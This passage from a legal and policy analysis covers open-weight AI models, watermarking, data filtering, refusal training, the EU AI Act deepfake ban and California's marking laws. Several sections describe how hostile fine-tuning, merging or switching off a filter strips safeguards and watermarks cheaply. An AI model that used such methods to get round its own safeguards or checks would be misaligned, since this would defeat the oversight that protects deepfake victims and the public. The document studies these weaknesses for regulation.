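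Losing the watermark also doesn't leave the user with a less fluent model. After 1,500 steps of training on mathematics, the perplexity of Xue and colleagues' model was back at 3.6, while detection had dropped to 17%.

The OpenStamp watermark works only if the developer keeps the model's original final layer secret, because anyone with both versions of the layer could work out the difference. The developer therefore has to run the detector as a service, and a firm that builds on the weights depends on that service to meet its own legal duty to make detection possible. The method also does not work for models whose unmarked weights are already public.

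All these durability tests used text models with at most 8 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b is roughly fifteen times that size. There is less evidence on image models, which matter more for deepfakes. Xue and colleagues marked one image generator with 90% detection and a 4.6% worse score on a standard measure of image quality, but this result does not measure the mark's durability.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

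Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns certain material and therefore can't easily reveal it. Filtering doesn't help with watermarks, but it is relevant to the other required controls. EU texts mention it as a possible safeguard against both sexual deepfakes and the risks of the most capable models.

How well filtering training data works depends on what the developer wants to keep out. The survey by Casper and colleagues reviews experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered the training documents in several stages. This took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting model withstood thousands of steps of further training. These results come from the model's own developers, and O'Brien is also an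 author of the survey, so they are not independent evidence.

Filtering has also failed. Wallace and colleagues (2025) found that one version made no useful difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why, because developers seldom publish how much data they filtered or how much computation they used to do it.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering an entire field of science or engineering out of the training data can produce a lasting safeguard, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, does not. The likely reason is that a model needs a great deal of text to learn virology but only a few examples to learn to be rude. Very narrow scientific topics are also hard to filter out, perhaps because the model can infer them from related material.

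Filtering abusive images out of the training data is worth doing, but it probably won't be enough by itself to prevent sexual deepfakes. A model that can draw faces and bodies for ordinary purposes already has much of the ability needed to make them, and someone else can add the rest through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

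A filtered model can also use information that it finds or that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues showed that their filtered model, which had little knowledge of biological threats, could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. This limitation matters more as developers connect models to web search.

### Training a model to resist changes

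If a model has already learned something dangerous, developers can also train it to refuse certain requests or to "unlearn" a subject, and then try to make the change hard to reverse. One approach simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives, much as Scharff and colleagues did with merging. Another trains the model on false information about dangerous procedures, but the effect doesn't reliably carry over to related questions and can interfere with the model's answers on other subjects.

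Casper and colleagues find that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods of refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test those methods, the best of them withstand only several hundred steps.

That gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because one step normally covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring an attacker's effort, so claims of resistance are hard to compare. Methods that resist attack for longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which ordinary users notice.

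Cost is a better measure of what resistance is worth. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but nobody has established this. Resistant training can make misuse slower and more expensive, which may deter a casual user, but it can't do much about a capable group willing to remove the safeguards once and share the result.

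Few developers check how well their safeguards withstand attack. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the firm Alice brought the subject to a wider audience by testing the safeguards on open-weight models.

### What the law can ask for

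Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires a mark to meet its quality standards only "as far as this is technically feasible", which depends partly on the kind of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Read literally, that qualification doesn't apply to the duty to mark the output at all, which is in a separate sentence. A provider therefore can't leave its output unmarked on the ground that every known watermark is fragile.

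The lack of a durable way to build marking into a model's weights does not excuse a firm that runs the model on its own servers, because marking output at run time is feasible and common. Much the same should apply to a firm that sells an app for home computers, because it chooses the app's software and can include marking, even if a determined user could replace that software.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* allows a firm that relies on a watermark in the weights to rely on the laboratory's test results too, though the firm stays responsible for its own product. If the firm has fine-tuned the model, those results are poor evidence about the version it sells, so an authority could reasonably ask it to repeat the test on that version, particularly on the subject of the fine-tuning. Signatories already undertake to test under realistic conditions, before release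 and regularly afterwards. If the new test showed that the detector caught only 17% of the firm's output, the firm would have little choice but to add a mark at run time.

An authority can ask much less of a laboratory that only publishes weights, since Article 50 doesn't bind it. The code encourages model developers who sign it to apply watermarks at the model level and to provide a detector before release, but it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It also uses "model watermarking" to mean a watermark added to the content while the model runs, so a laboratory could arguably follow this advice by publishing a watermarking step alongside its weights. Anyone who runs the model could then skip that step.

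The code's robustness standard has a similar gap. Its examples of what a mark should withstand include compression, cropping, translation, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks on the mark, all of which change the content after the model has produced it. The examples do not include fine-tuning or merging, which change the model itself. A watermark could withstand everything listed and still be largely absent from the output of a fine-tuned copy.

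What counts as feasible can change without new legislation. The European Commission doesn't expect providers to use experimental techniques, and a few papers on fairly small models probably don't establish a generally acknowledged state of the art. If outside testers found that a watermark lasted in large models, authorities could start to expect it from firms whose apps run on users' own machines.

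Under the separate duty to reduce systemic risk, the AI Office could ask more of a laboratory whose model carries that risk. It might request durability results showing how much output a watermark detector catches from the original model, from compressed copies, and from copies given a fixed amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Requesting durability results would also make sense for refusal training and data filtering. Such requests would be easier to defend than demanding a durable safeguard, because any competent laboratory can run the tests, while no outside test has yet confirmed that any watermark survives further training.

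## When is releasing a model without safeguards itself unlawful?

Since 2 December 2026, it has been unlawful in the European Union to release an AI system that readily generates sexual deepfakes of real people, or child sexual abuse material, without reasonable and adequate safeguards. An open-source licence is no defence, but a developer who publishes only weights may fall outside the ban because it applies to AI systems. Separate duties bind developers who publish the weights of the most capable models, and in practice these duties can rule out an open release. California nearly went further in 2024 with a bill that would have held developers responsible for modified copies of their models, but the law it adopted a year later mainly requires them to publish their safety plans.

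A provider who breaks the new EU ban should not have offered the system at all, at least in that form. The marking duty in Article 50 is different, because a provider who breaks it can go on offering the system after adding the missing marks to its output.

### The test for a provider

The European Union put the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act forbids outright. One part of the ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other part covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an older EU directive. An authority has to answer up to four questions to decide whether a provider has broken either part.

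1. Does the system generate or alter such material?
2. Is that its intended purpose? If so, the ban applies.
3. If not, is such material still a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, given the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features, without significant technical modification? If not, the release is lawful.
4. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards, which reliably prevent the material and also correct any misuse that comes to light? If not, the ban applies.

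The first question excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies and the brightening of an existing nude photograph. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, pointed out that the ban would not cover many of the images that led to calls for it. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had flooded the site with sexualised pictures of women from late December 2025, and many showed the women in bikinis.

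The amending regulation doesn't define "reproducible". A one-off image presumably isn't enough, but a low failure rate is more serious when people run the system themselves. If a generator produces a forbidden image once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a user who leaves it running overnight has a 63% chance of at least one such image after 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance after 3,000. If the system were hosted, the host would have a good chance of noticing the attempts and closing the account.

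Under Recital 12, part of the non-binding preamble that courts use to interpret the rules, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This is stricter than the marking duty, which requires a mark to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. A provider whose safeguard is the best available but doesn't work well enough still seems to be barred from releasing the system, though the word "reasonable" leaves some room to argue.

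William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm briefing, advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether their system could foreseeably produce the material, evidence that they tested the safeguards, and a process for acting on reports. It also suggests that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that they were adequate. A model licence term forbidding sexual deepfakes is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

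The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €280,000, and one with €1 billion risks up to €70 million. Companies one size above medium, which the EU calls "small mid-caps", get the lower figure for marking breaches but not for breaches of the ban, so one with a turnover of €100 million could face the full €35 million. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also go to court themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

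### Why an open-source licence does not help

The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50, so a provider can't avoid Article 5's ban by using an open-source licence. A generator that passes the four-question test doesn't fall under Article 5, so the exemption doesn't affect whether it is banned.

A better argument for a developer of open weights is that weights are not a system. The marking duty and this ban both concern AI systems, so the distinction that limits the duty seems to limit the ban too. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for the Swedish internet-freedom site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) similarly thinks the ban can cover someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for making the forbidden material, but doesn't obviously cover distributing the weights alone.

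The regulation gives some support to both sides. Its articles mention only systems, but recital 12 gives open-source release as an example of how a provider might distribute a system, so lawmakers clearly expected the ban to cover some open-source releases. An authority would probably resist a reading that let a developer avoid the ban by leaving someone else to upload the interface.

The gap causes the most difficulty for add-ons such as LoRAs, small files of extra weights that change what a larger model produces when a user loads the two together. Alexandersson treats a developer who makes a LoRA to undress people in images as a provider. That would suit the purpose of the ban, but a LoRA can't generate anything by itself, and it looks like a component under the reasoning in the European Commission's marking guidelines. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the ban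 until 8 January 2027, so it could still settle the point.

### Three releases compared

For example, three commercial developers each release an image generator that anyone can install and use, so there is clearly a system on the market.

The first has fine-tuned a model to remove clothing from photographs of real people. This release fails at the second question. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the description on the download page would be the main evidence. A disclaimer that the tool is only for consenting adults wouldn't help much, because recital 12 expects the provider of such a tool to distribute it in a way that allows reliable collection and proof of consent from the person in the picture. A website could at least attempt this. A program that runs on the user's own machine, out of contact with its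 provider, hardly can. (Consent is no defence for child sexual abuse material. The exception there is for conduct that national law permits, such as police work and safety testing.)

The second developer removed nude images from the data before training a general-purpose image model. An authority would test the model with ordinary requests, including requests to edit ordinary photographs. If no realistic nudity resulted, the forbidden material would not be reproducible and the release would be lawful. Somebody could add the ability by training the model on nude images, but teaching a model something it never learned is probably a significant technical modification. If the filter had missed enough images that testers could still produce the material, the developer would have to show that the safeguards were adequate overall.

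Filtering nude images out of the training data also makes a model worse at anatomical illustration and figure drawing. The regulation doesn't require this filtering. Recital 12 states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and it lists several other safeguards.

The third developer trained a model on unfiltered data and relies on a separate program that checks each finished image and blocks nudity. Anyone who downloads the model can switch that program off. Safeguards have to withstand reasonably foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and this step is both foreseeable and minor. The release is therefore probably unlawful, though the same model and filter could be lawful as a service hosted on the developer's own website.

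Refusal training is a harder case than any of these. It is part of the weights, so a user has to alter the model to remove it, but hostile fine-tuning does that easily. Whether this alteration is "significant" depends on whether the word refers to the technical change or the cost. Retraining a model is a more serious technical change than switching off a filter, but it can cost very little. The regulation doesn't define the phrase, though its meaning matters greatly to careful developers of open models.

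Many existing tools would fail without any modification. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, July 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. Moderation of any kind was rare, at 3%. A provider whose tool responds like this can hardly argue that the outcome is unforeseeable or hard to reproduce.

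### When somebody else removes the safeguard

A provider remains responsible after release. Under recital 12, if people get round the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recital specifically mentions open-source releases. A company that runs a website may have to track and report misuse. A developer can't do this once people have downloaded its system, but it can publish a corrected version, take down the old one and warn users.

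This concession applies only to correction. The recital's standard for preventive measures is that they be "reasonable for the specific AI system", with no mention of open source. An open release therefore seems to need safeguards roughly as good as a hosted system's on the first day, and arguably better ones, because the developer can't repair the copies later.

A business that deliberately uses a system to make the forbidden material breaks the ban, no matter how good the provider's safeguards were. It doesn't break the ban by using a system with no safeguards to draw landscapes, or by accidentally producing a forbidden image.

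The ban is less clear about private individuals. Alexandersson reads it as covering them. William Fry points to the Act's exemption for purely personal use and concludes that their conduct is largely a matter for national criminal law. That reading fits the text better. According to Seck and Maier, an EU directive on violence against women will require every member state, from 2027, to criminalise making such material and then making it accessible to the public. Someone who makes sexual deepfakes of an adult at home and shows them to nobody may be outside both the Act and the directive, though national law may go further.

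AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss human rights organisation, supported the ban in its April 2026 policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), but wanted clearer protection for careful providers. It argued that no provider can guarantee that a safeguard will hold, since users share ways round safeguards in online forums. It wanted the ban to exempt systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. AlgorithmWatch also argued that a third party that builds on a model and removes its safeguards should be liable, and that the ban should apply to the new system. It asked lawmakers to consider extra protection for open-source providers who take reasonable precautions.

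In the final text, "significant technical modification" serves much the same function as "considerable effort", and anyone who puts a version with the safeguards removed on the market as a system becomes a provider in their own right. But the regulation has no general rule that transfers liability from the original provider to the person who removed the safeguards, and the original provider must still respond to reports of circumvention.

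AlgorithmWatch's proposal is fair between those two parties, because the person who strips the model's safeguards creates the dangerous version. In practice, though, that person is often anonymous or outside the EU, which would leave victims with nobody to hold responsible. The proposal might also protect fewer developers than AlgorithmWatch hopes, because most safeguards are so easy to remove.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that member states disagreed in February about how wide the ban should be. Spain, which called its proposal a red line, wanted to ban systems that create false intimate images with harmful results, whether that was the objective or only the effect. This could have covered a general image generator however good its safeguards were. France wanted to ban only systems *designed* to generate sexual content without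 consent or child sexual abuse material, so a general image generator would have fallen outside the ban even if it had no safeguards. The test the EU adopted lies between the two. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Finland objected to anything that might delay the wider package of amendments.

Some campaigners think the result is too narrow. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. In eight cases they found manipulated images still online, and 22 members appeared on pages that linked directly to a tool for making such images. They want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models too. Their audit is good evidence that the harm is widespread among women in politics,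 but it doesn't show how many of the images came from open-weight models.

### Duties on the most capable models

A laboratory that publishes only weights may not be covered by the ban. But if its model carries systemic risk, the laboratory must still test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whatever the licence.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (Society for Computers and Law, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025).

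None of these duties forbids publishing weights as such. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models comes closer. Under its safety chapter, signatories may release a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, taking its openness into account. They have to choose safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. Their tests also have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could. When the weights are public, a realistic attacker can fine-tune the model, so a laboratory has to assess it roughly as if it had no refusal training.

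If only refusal training stops a model from giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, a company that hosts it can add filters, monitor users and restrict the riskiest features to vetted researchers. The company might then reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable. A laboratory that wants to publish the weights cannot use those measures. It would have trouble reaching the same judgment unless it had kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and if it could not reach that judgment, the code would require it to withhold the weights.

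The laboratory makes this judgment itself, which is a weakness, although the AI Office can challenge it. Seck and Maier complain that the code also lets providers decide whether to assess the risk of sexual deepfakes at all. The duties cover only models with systemic risk, so they don't apply to a developer who publishes bare weights for an ordinary image model that readily produces sexual deepfakes. The Article 5 ban may not apply either.

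### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their "derivatives", including modified copies, from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

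The bill counted unmodified copies of a model as derivatives, along with fine-tuned copies unless the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing refusal training takes far less than that, so the original developer would have remained answerable for the stripped copy. AlgorithmWatch proposed nearly the opposite in Europe. But the bill required developers to take only reasonable care, and they had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

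Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting. These objections had little to do with open weights.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the duty of care over derivatives and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model above the threshold, whether they host it or publish the weights. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

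A release can break SB 53 if the developer doesn't publish the required documents, misleads the public about the risks, or departs from its own framework. If a large developer promises in its framework not to publish weights until the model has passed a hostile fine-tuning test, publishing them before then is a violation, but a developer that never made such a promise can publish without the test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need a framework. Stronger federal bills are pending.

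### Does the law ask developers to foresee everything?

Developers often object to rules like these, arguing that nobody can foresee every modification. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument against SB 1047. People may combine a model with software that didn't exist when its developer released it, or train it for a purpose that nobody had thought of. Small developers and universities are the least able to predict such changes, and the risk of a heavy fine could lead them to keep harmless models closed.

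Neither SB 1047 nor the EU ban requires this. Both set a standard of reasonableness, which courts have long applied to other products. A ladder maker should expect people to stand on the top step, but not to use the ladder as a bridge between two roofs. The developer of a realistic image generator can easily foresee that some people will use it to make fake nude images of women.

This answers the objection, but it is less reassuring for open-weight developers than it sounds. People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer who publishes a capable model today can expect the same to happen to it. If foreseeability were the only test, the original developer would often be responsible. The protection in the EU ban comes from the limit on significant technical modification, and SB 1047 had nothing similar except its very high cost threshold.

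Developers can't work out where that limit lies through better foresight, but the European Commission could clarify it in its final guidelines by stating whether a short fine-tuning run on ordinary hardware counts as significant. If it does, good refusal training might be enough for an open image generator. Otherwise, developers would have to rely mostly on filtering their training data.

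## Can licences and hosting sites carry a control downstream?

Licences are a weak way to keep a required control on downloaded weights. Most open-weight licences don't require users to keep it, courts may decide that nobody owns copyright in weights, and a person who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to any terms. California first relied on licences to keep machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but in September 2026 it placed a legal duty directly on people who alter a model. From 1 January 2027 it will also ban hosting sites from knowingly offering generative systems that don't mark their output. That ban could achieve more than licences, because hosting sites are far easier to find than users. However, it is poorly drafted and can't stop copies from spreading by other routes.

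### What open-weight licences ask for

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Of these, 307 had permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63), which let anyone use, change and share a model for almost any purpose. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. Another 75 stated no licence.

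In 89 of the 106 cases, the use policy was part of a custom licence, such as the one Meta wrote for its Llama models. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, but neither the licences nor the pages describing the models mention it.

A use policy may also leave the control itself unprotected, for example by forbidding people to make sexual deepfakes but not to remove the filter that blocks them. To protect the filter or a watermark, a licence has to restrict changes to the model, but open licences exist in large part to allow changes.

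A developer can't easily add such a restriction to a standard licence. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences, rules out limits on what people may use the software for. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 overrides any separate use policy, because it grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing on copies. If a developer publishes an image model under Apache 2.0 and asks users on its website to keep the watermark, a user who removes it still complies with the licence.

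### Whom a licence binds

A licence can work through contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it, or through copyright. Copyright binds everyone, because nobody may copy a protected work without permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright.

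US courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. Copyright requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights during training. Chae and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, therefore think protection is unlikely. A developer could reply that people chose the training data and designed the model, but a downloader copies only the weights, and nobody chose their individual values.

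Copyright protects software that people write, including a filter or marking program published alongside the weights, but this helps little because users can leave the program out.

Suppose a laboratory requires people to click "I agree" before downloading its image model, and one of the terms is to keep the watermark. Ana agrees, downloads the model, and uploads a copy to another site without the terms. Ben downloads Ana's copy and trains the watermark away. If copyright protects the weights, Ben needed the laboratory's permission to copy them, and the laboratory can sue him even though the two have never dealt with each other. If copyright doesn't protect them, the laboratory has only its contract with Ana, because Ben never agreed to the terms. It may be able to sue Ana for republishing the model without them.

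Even Ana might not be bound by the terms if the laboratory had only linked to them at the bottom of the page, because US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a site's users could miss. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that amounts to a copyright claim, and courts disagree about when it does. Even if the laboratory won, it would have trouble showing that a missing watermark had cost it any money.

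A company that hosts its model avoids these problems, since it can simply close the account of anyone who breaks its terms.

Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models, with the use policy built in. Such licences would remove the contradiction with Apache 2.0 and make it harder for users to say they never saw the terms. But the licences wouldn't settle the copyright question, so Ben's position would be much the same.

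### California's revocation rule

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires developers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in the output, but it doesn't require one in text. The mark contains the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. In its original form, the Act applied only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

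Such a developer had to require its licensees by contract to keep the system able to produce the mark. If the developer knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

A company that licenses its model to a dozen corporate customers could follow these rules fairly easily. A developer using a standard open licence such as Apache 2.0 could not, because that licence doesn't require users to keep a mark, and its terms make the grant of rights irrevocable. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to the rules. They argued that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, and that revoking them conflicts with how they work in practice.

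The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected the coalition's account and called parts of it false. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, also wanted to keep termination and noted that it has precedent in open-source practice. Some open-source licences do provide for it. The GNU General Public License, for instance, ends automatically for anyone who breaks its conditions, although people who received copies from that person keep their rights as long as they comply.

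But a licence can end for breach only if it has a condition to break. Apache 2.0 and MIT, which together cover 286 of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' sample, have no condition about marks. Developers using either one would have needed a different licence, or extra terms that would probably have made the licence no longer open source, so the coalition had the better argument on this point.

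WITNESS had a good reason to want some consequence for licensees. If developers have to mark content while people who alter the models face no penalty, the public will see both marked and unmarked AI content and learn not to rely on marks. But revoking the licence was a poor remedy, because it matters only to someone who needs the developer's permission.

### A duty on the licensee instead

California replaced the revocation rule through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, less than two months after the original rules did. A March draft would have cut the deadline for revoking a licence to 48 hours, according to a California Legislature analysis. The July draft still required developers to terminate the licence, but the final text, as published by CalMatters, gives them a choice.

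| | SB 942, from 2 August 2026 | SB 1000, from 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over a million monthly visitors or users | All whose systems are publicly accessible in California |
| When licensing a system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function | Tell the licensee about its duties under the Act |
| On learning that a licensee has removed the function | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licensee's authorisation or notify the licensee that it is breaking the law |
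| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | After a notice, restore compliance or stop using and sharing the system, and report back within 96 hours |
| If the licensee ignores this | A prosecutor can seek a court order | The developer must report the licensee to the Attorney General |

A developer can now leave an irrevocable licence in place and send the licensee a notice. SB 1000 then requires the licensee to stop, so the state doesn't have to prove that copyright protects the weights or that anybody accepted a contract. Terminating the licence without a notice doesn't trigger that duty, and someone whose authorisation has ended could still argue that they never needed it.

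One gap in the new rule is that the Act doesn't define "licensee". An Apache licence grants permission directly to everyone who receives a copy, so Ben would normally be the laboratory's licensee even though he got the model from Ana. But he could claim that he isn't a licensee if Ana had deleted the licence file, or if copyright doesn't protect weights and he therefore never needed permission.

The developer also has to act only if it *knows* that an *identifiable* licensee has altered the system. Ben may be known only by a user name, and it's unclear whether that makes him identifiable. SB 1000 expressly exempts developers from any duty to monitor or investigate their licensees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, quotes the industry group TechNet complaining that the bill left developers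 to police their customers. The exemption addresses much of that complaint, but it means that a developer who never checks will seldom have to send a notice.

When a developer does act, the process can take a week, because the developer has 72 hours to send the notice and the licensee has 96 hours to respond. As worded, the 96-hour limit may apply only to the report, but the law-firm briefing *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) treats it as a deadline for fixing the system too. In that week, an altered image model with 1% of gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads would be downloaded about 7,000 times, and a notice to the person who made it wouldn't affect those copies.

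SB 1000 may apply to Ben directly if he republishes the altered model. With the million-user threshold gone, the Act covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. That could include Ben, depending on whether altering a model counts as producing a system. He would then have to mark the output as far as technically feasible and either offer a free tool for checking the mark or direct users to someone else's. The EU's test of commercial activity might protect a hobbyist like him, but California has no such test.

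### What the hosting ban covers

California's AB 853, adopted in October 2025, prohibits hosting sites from knowingly making available a generative system that does not place the disclosures described in the Act's marking section. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's marking duty does not cover hosting sites.

The definition covers any website or app that offers a generative system's source code or weights for download by a California resident, whether free or paid. It has no minimum size, so a university's project page or a laboratory's own download page can count. By contrast, the Act's separate duties on social networks and search engines begin at two million monthly users.

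AB 853 defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the ban on a "GenAI system hosting platform". A host could argue that the ban applies to a kind of platform the Act never defines. A court would probably reject this, because no other definition fits and a California Legislature analysis used both names for the same thing. Lawmakers could have corrected the mismatch in 2026, but they reprinted the definition unchanged in SB 1000.

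Hosting sites seem to have received little attention. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered another amending bill, AB 2713, in April 2026, its staff summarised how AB 853 affected large platforms and camera makers but did not mention hosting sites. The final version of AB 2713, as posted on CalMatters, revises only the large platforms' duties.

**Small developers.** Until September 2026, it was unclear whether a host could offer an unmarked image model from a developer with fewer than a million monthly users. Hosts were banned from offering systems that don't place disclosures, but small developers had no duty to place them. SB 1000 largely settled this by deleting the threshold. It also dropped the visible label that users could choose to add, so hosts now need to consider only the hidden mark. Older guides, such as Mayer Brown's *New Obligations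 Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025), still list both the threshold and the visible label.

The Act's definition of a generative system includes text generators, which don't place any of the disclosures, so a literal reading of the ban would stop hosts from offering ordinary language models. A sensible court would read the ban as covering only disclosures that the Act requires, and the Act requires none for text. The same reading would protect systems that the Act exempts, such as assistive technology, which is exempt until 2029.

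AB 853's definition of a host expressly mentions weights, so a developer who releases only a model's weights is less likely to escape its ban than to escape EU law. An earlier California bill with a similar ban was less clear. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* raised the question of whether that bill would treat a model as a "system".

It is harder to decide whether a file of weights "places" a mark, because the same weights can produce marked images in one program and unmarked ones in another. If a repository includes a program that adds the mark by default, its host has a good argument that the system complies, even though users can switch programs. If it contains only weights, the host could argue that marking isn't technically feasible, and the developer's duty extends only to what is feasible. The state could answer that the developer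 should have included a marking program. The Act doesn't settle this question, and the compliance of many repositories may depend on it.

The ban also applies to old models. An image generator from 2022 needs a mark just as a new one does, even if its developer has since closed down and nobody is left to add it.

### When a host "knows"

A version of AB 853 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have banned hosts from offering unmarked systems, even unknowingly. Lawmakers later added "knowingly" but didn't define it.

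"Knowingly" probably means that the host knows the system doesn't place the required mark. If it meant only that the host knows it is offering the file, the amendment would have changed very little, because every host knows that in a general way. The host probably doesn't have to know that offering such a system is illegal. California's criminal code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts, not of the law, and a court could well take the same approach here.

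Suppose someone uploads an image model to a large hosting site and writes "no watermark" in the description. If no employee has read the description, the site probably doesn't know. The site does know if the Attorney General then writes to it with a link to the model and test results. Its knowledge is arguable if an automated scan flagged the phrase but nobody looked at the result, or if a user complained without giving evidence.

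The ban gives hosts a reason not to test models, because they must act on what they learn from testing but may be safe until somebody complains if they don't test. Lawmakers could have avoided this by requiring a modest check, such as asking each uploader whether the model marks its output. A cautious host may ask anyway, so that it can rely on the answer. It might also block a whole class of image models in California if that is cheaper than assessing each one.

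The two parts of California's law could support each other. A developer that reports a licensee to the Attorney General may also know where the altered model is available. The Act doesn't require the Attorney General to pass this on to the host, but if the Attorney General does, the host can no longer say it didn't know.

### What a host risks

The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. A separate clause counts each day of noncompliance as a new violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but not for hosts.

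A developer that fails to mark its output for 30 days therefore risks $150,000. A host that knowingly offers one unmarked model for the same 30 days may risk only $5,000, plus the state's legal costs if it loses. A prosecutor could try to count each model, or even each download, as a separate violation. At $5,000 per model, 100 models would cost the host $500,000. The Act doesn't rule out either approach, but a court may question whether lawmakers wanted hosts to pay per download when they spelled out daily penalties for everyone else.

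A large company could treat the $5,000-per-model penalty as a minor expense, and may care more about bad publicity and legal costs. A volunteer who runs a small hosting site would take the same penalty more seriously.

Hosts may also have a defence under federal law, which shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on that shield to strike down AB 2655, a California law requiring large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Hugging Face could make a similar argument about models its users upload. A laboratory offering its own weights could not, because it would be publishing its own material.

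### Copies that hosts don't control

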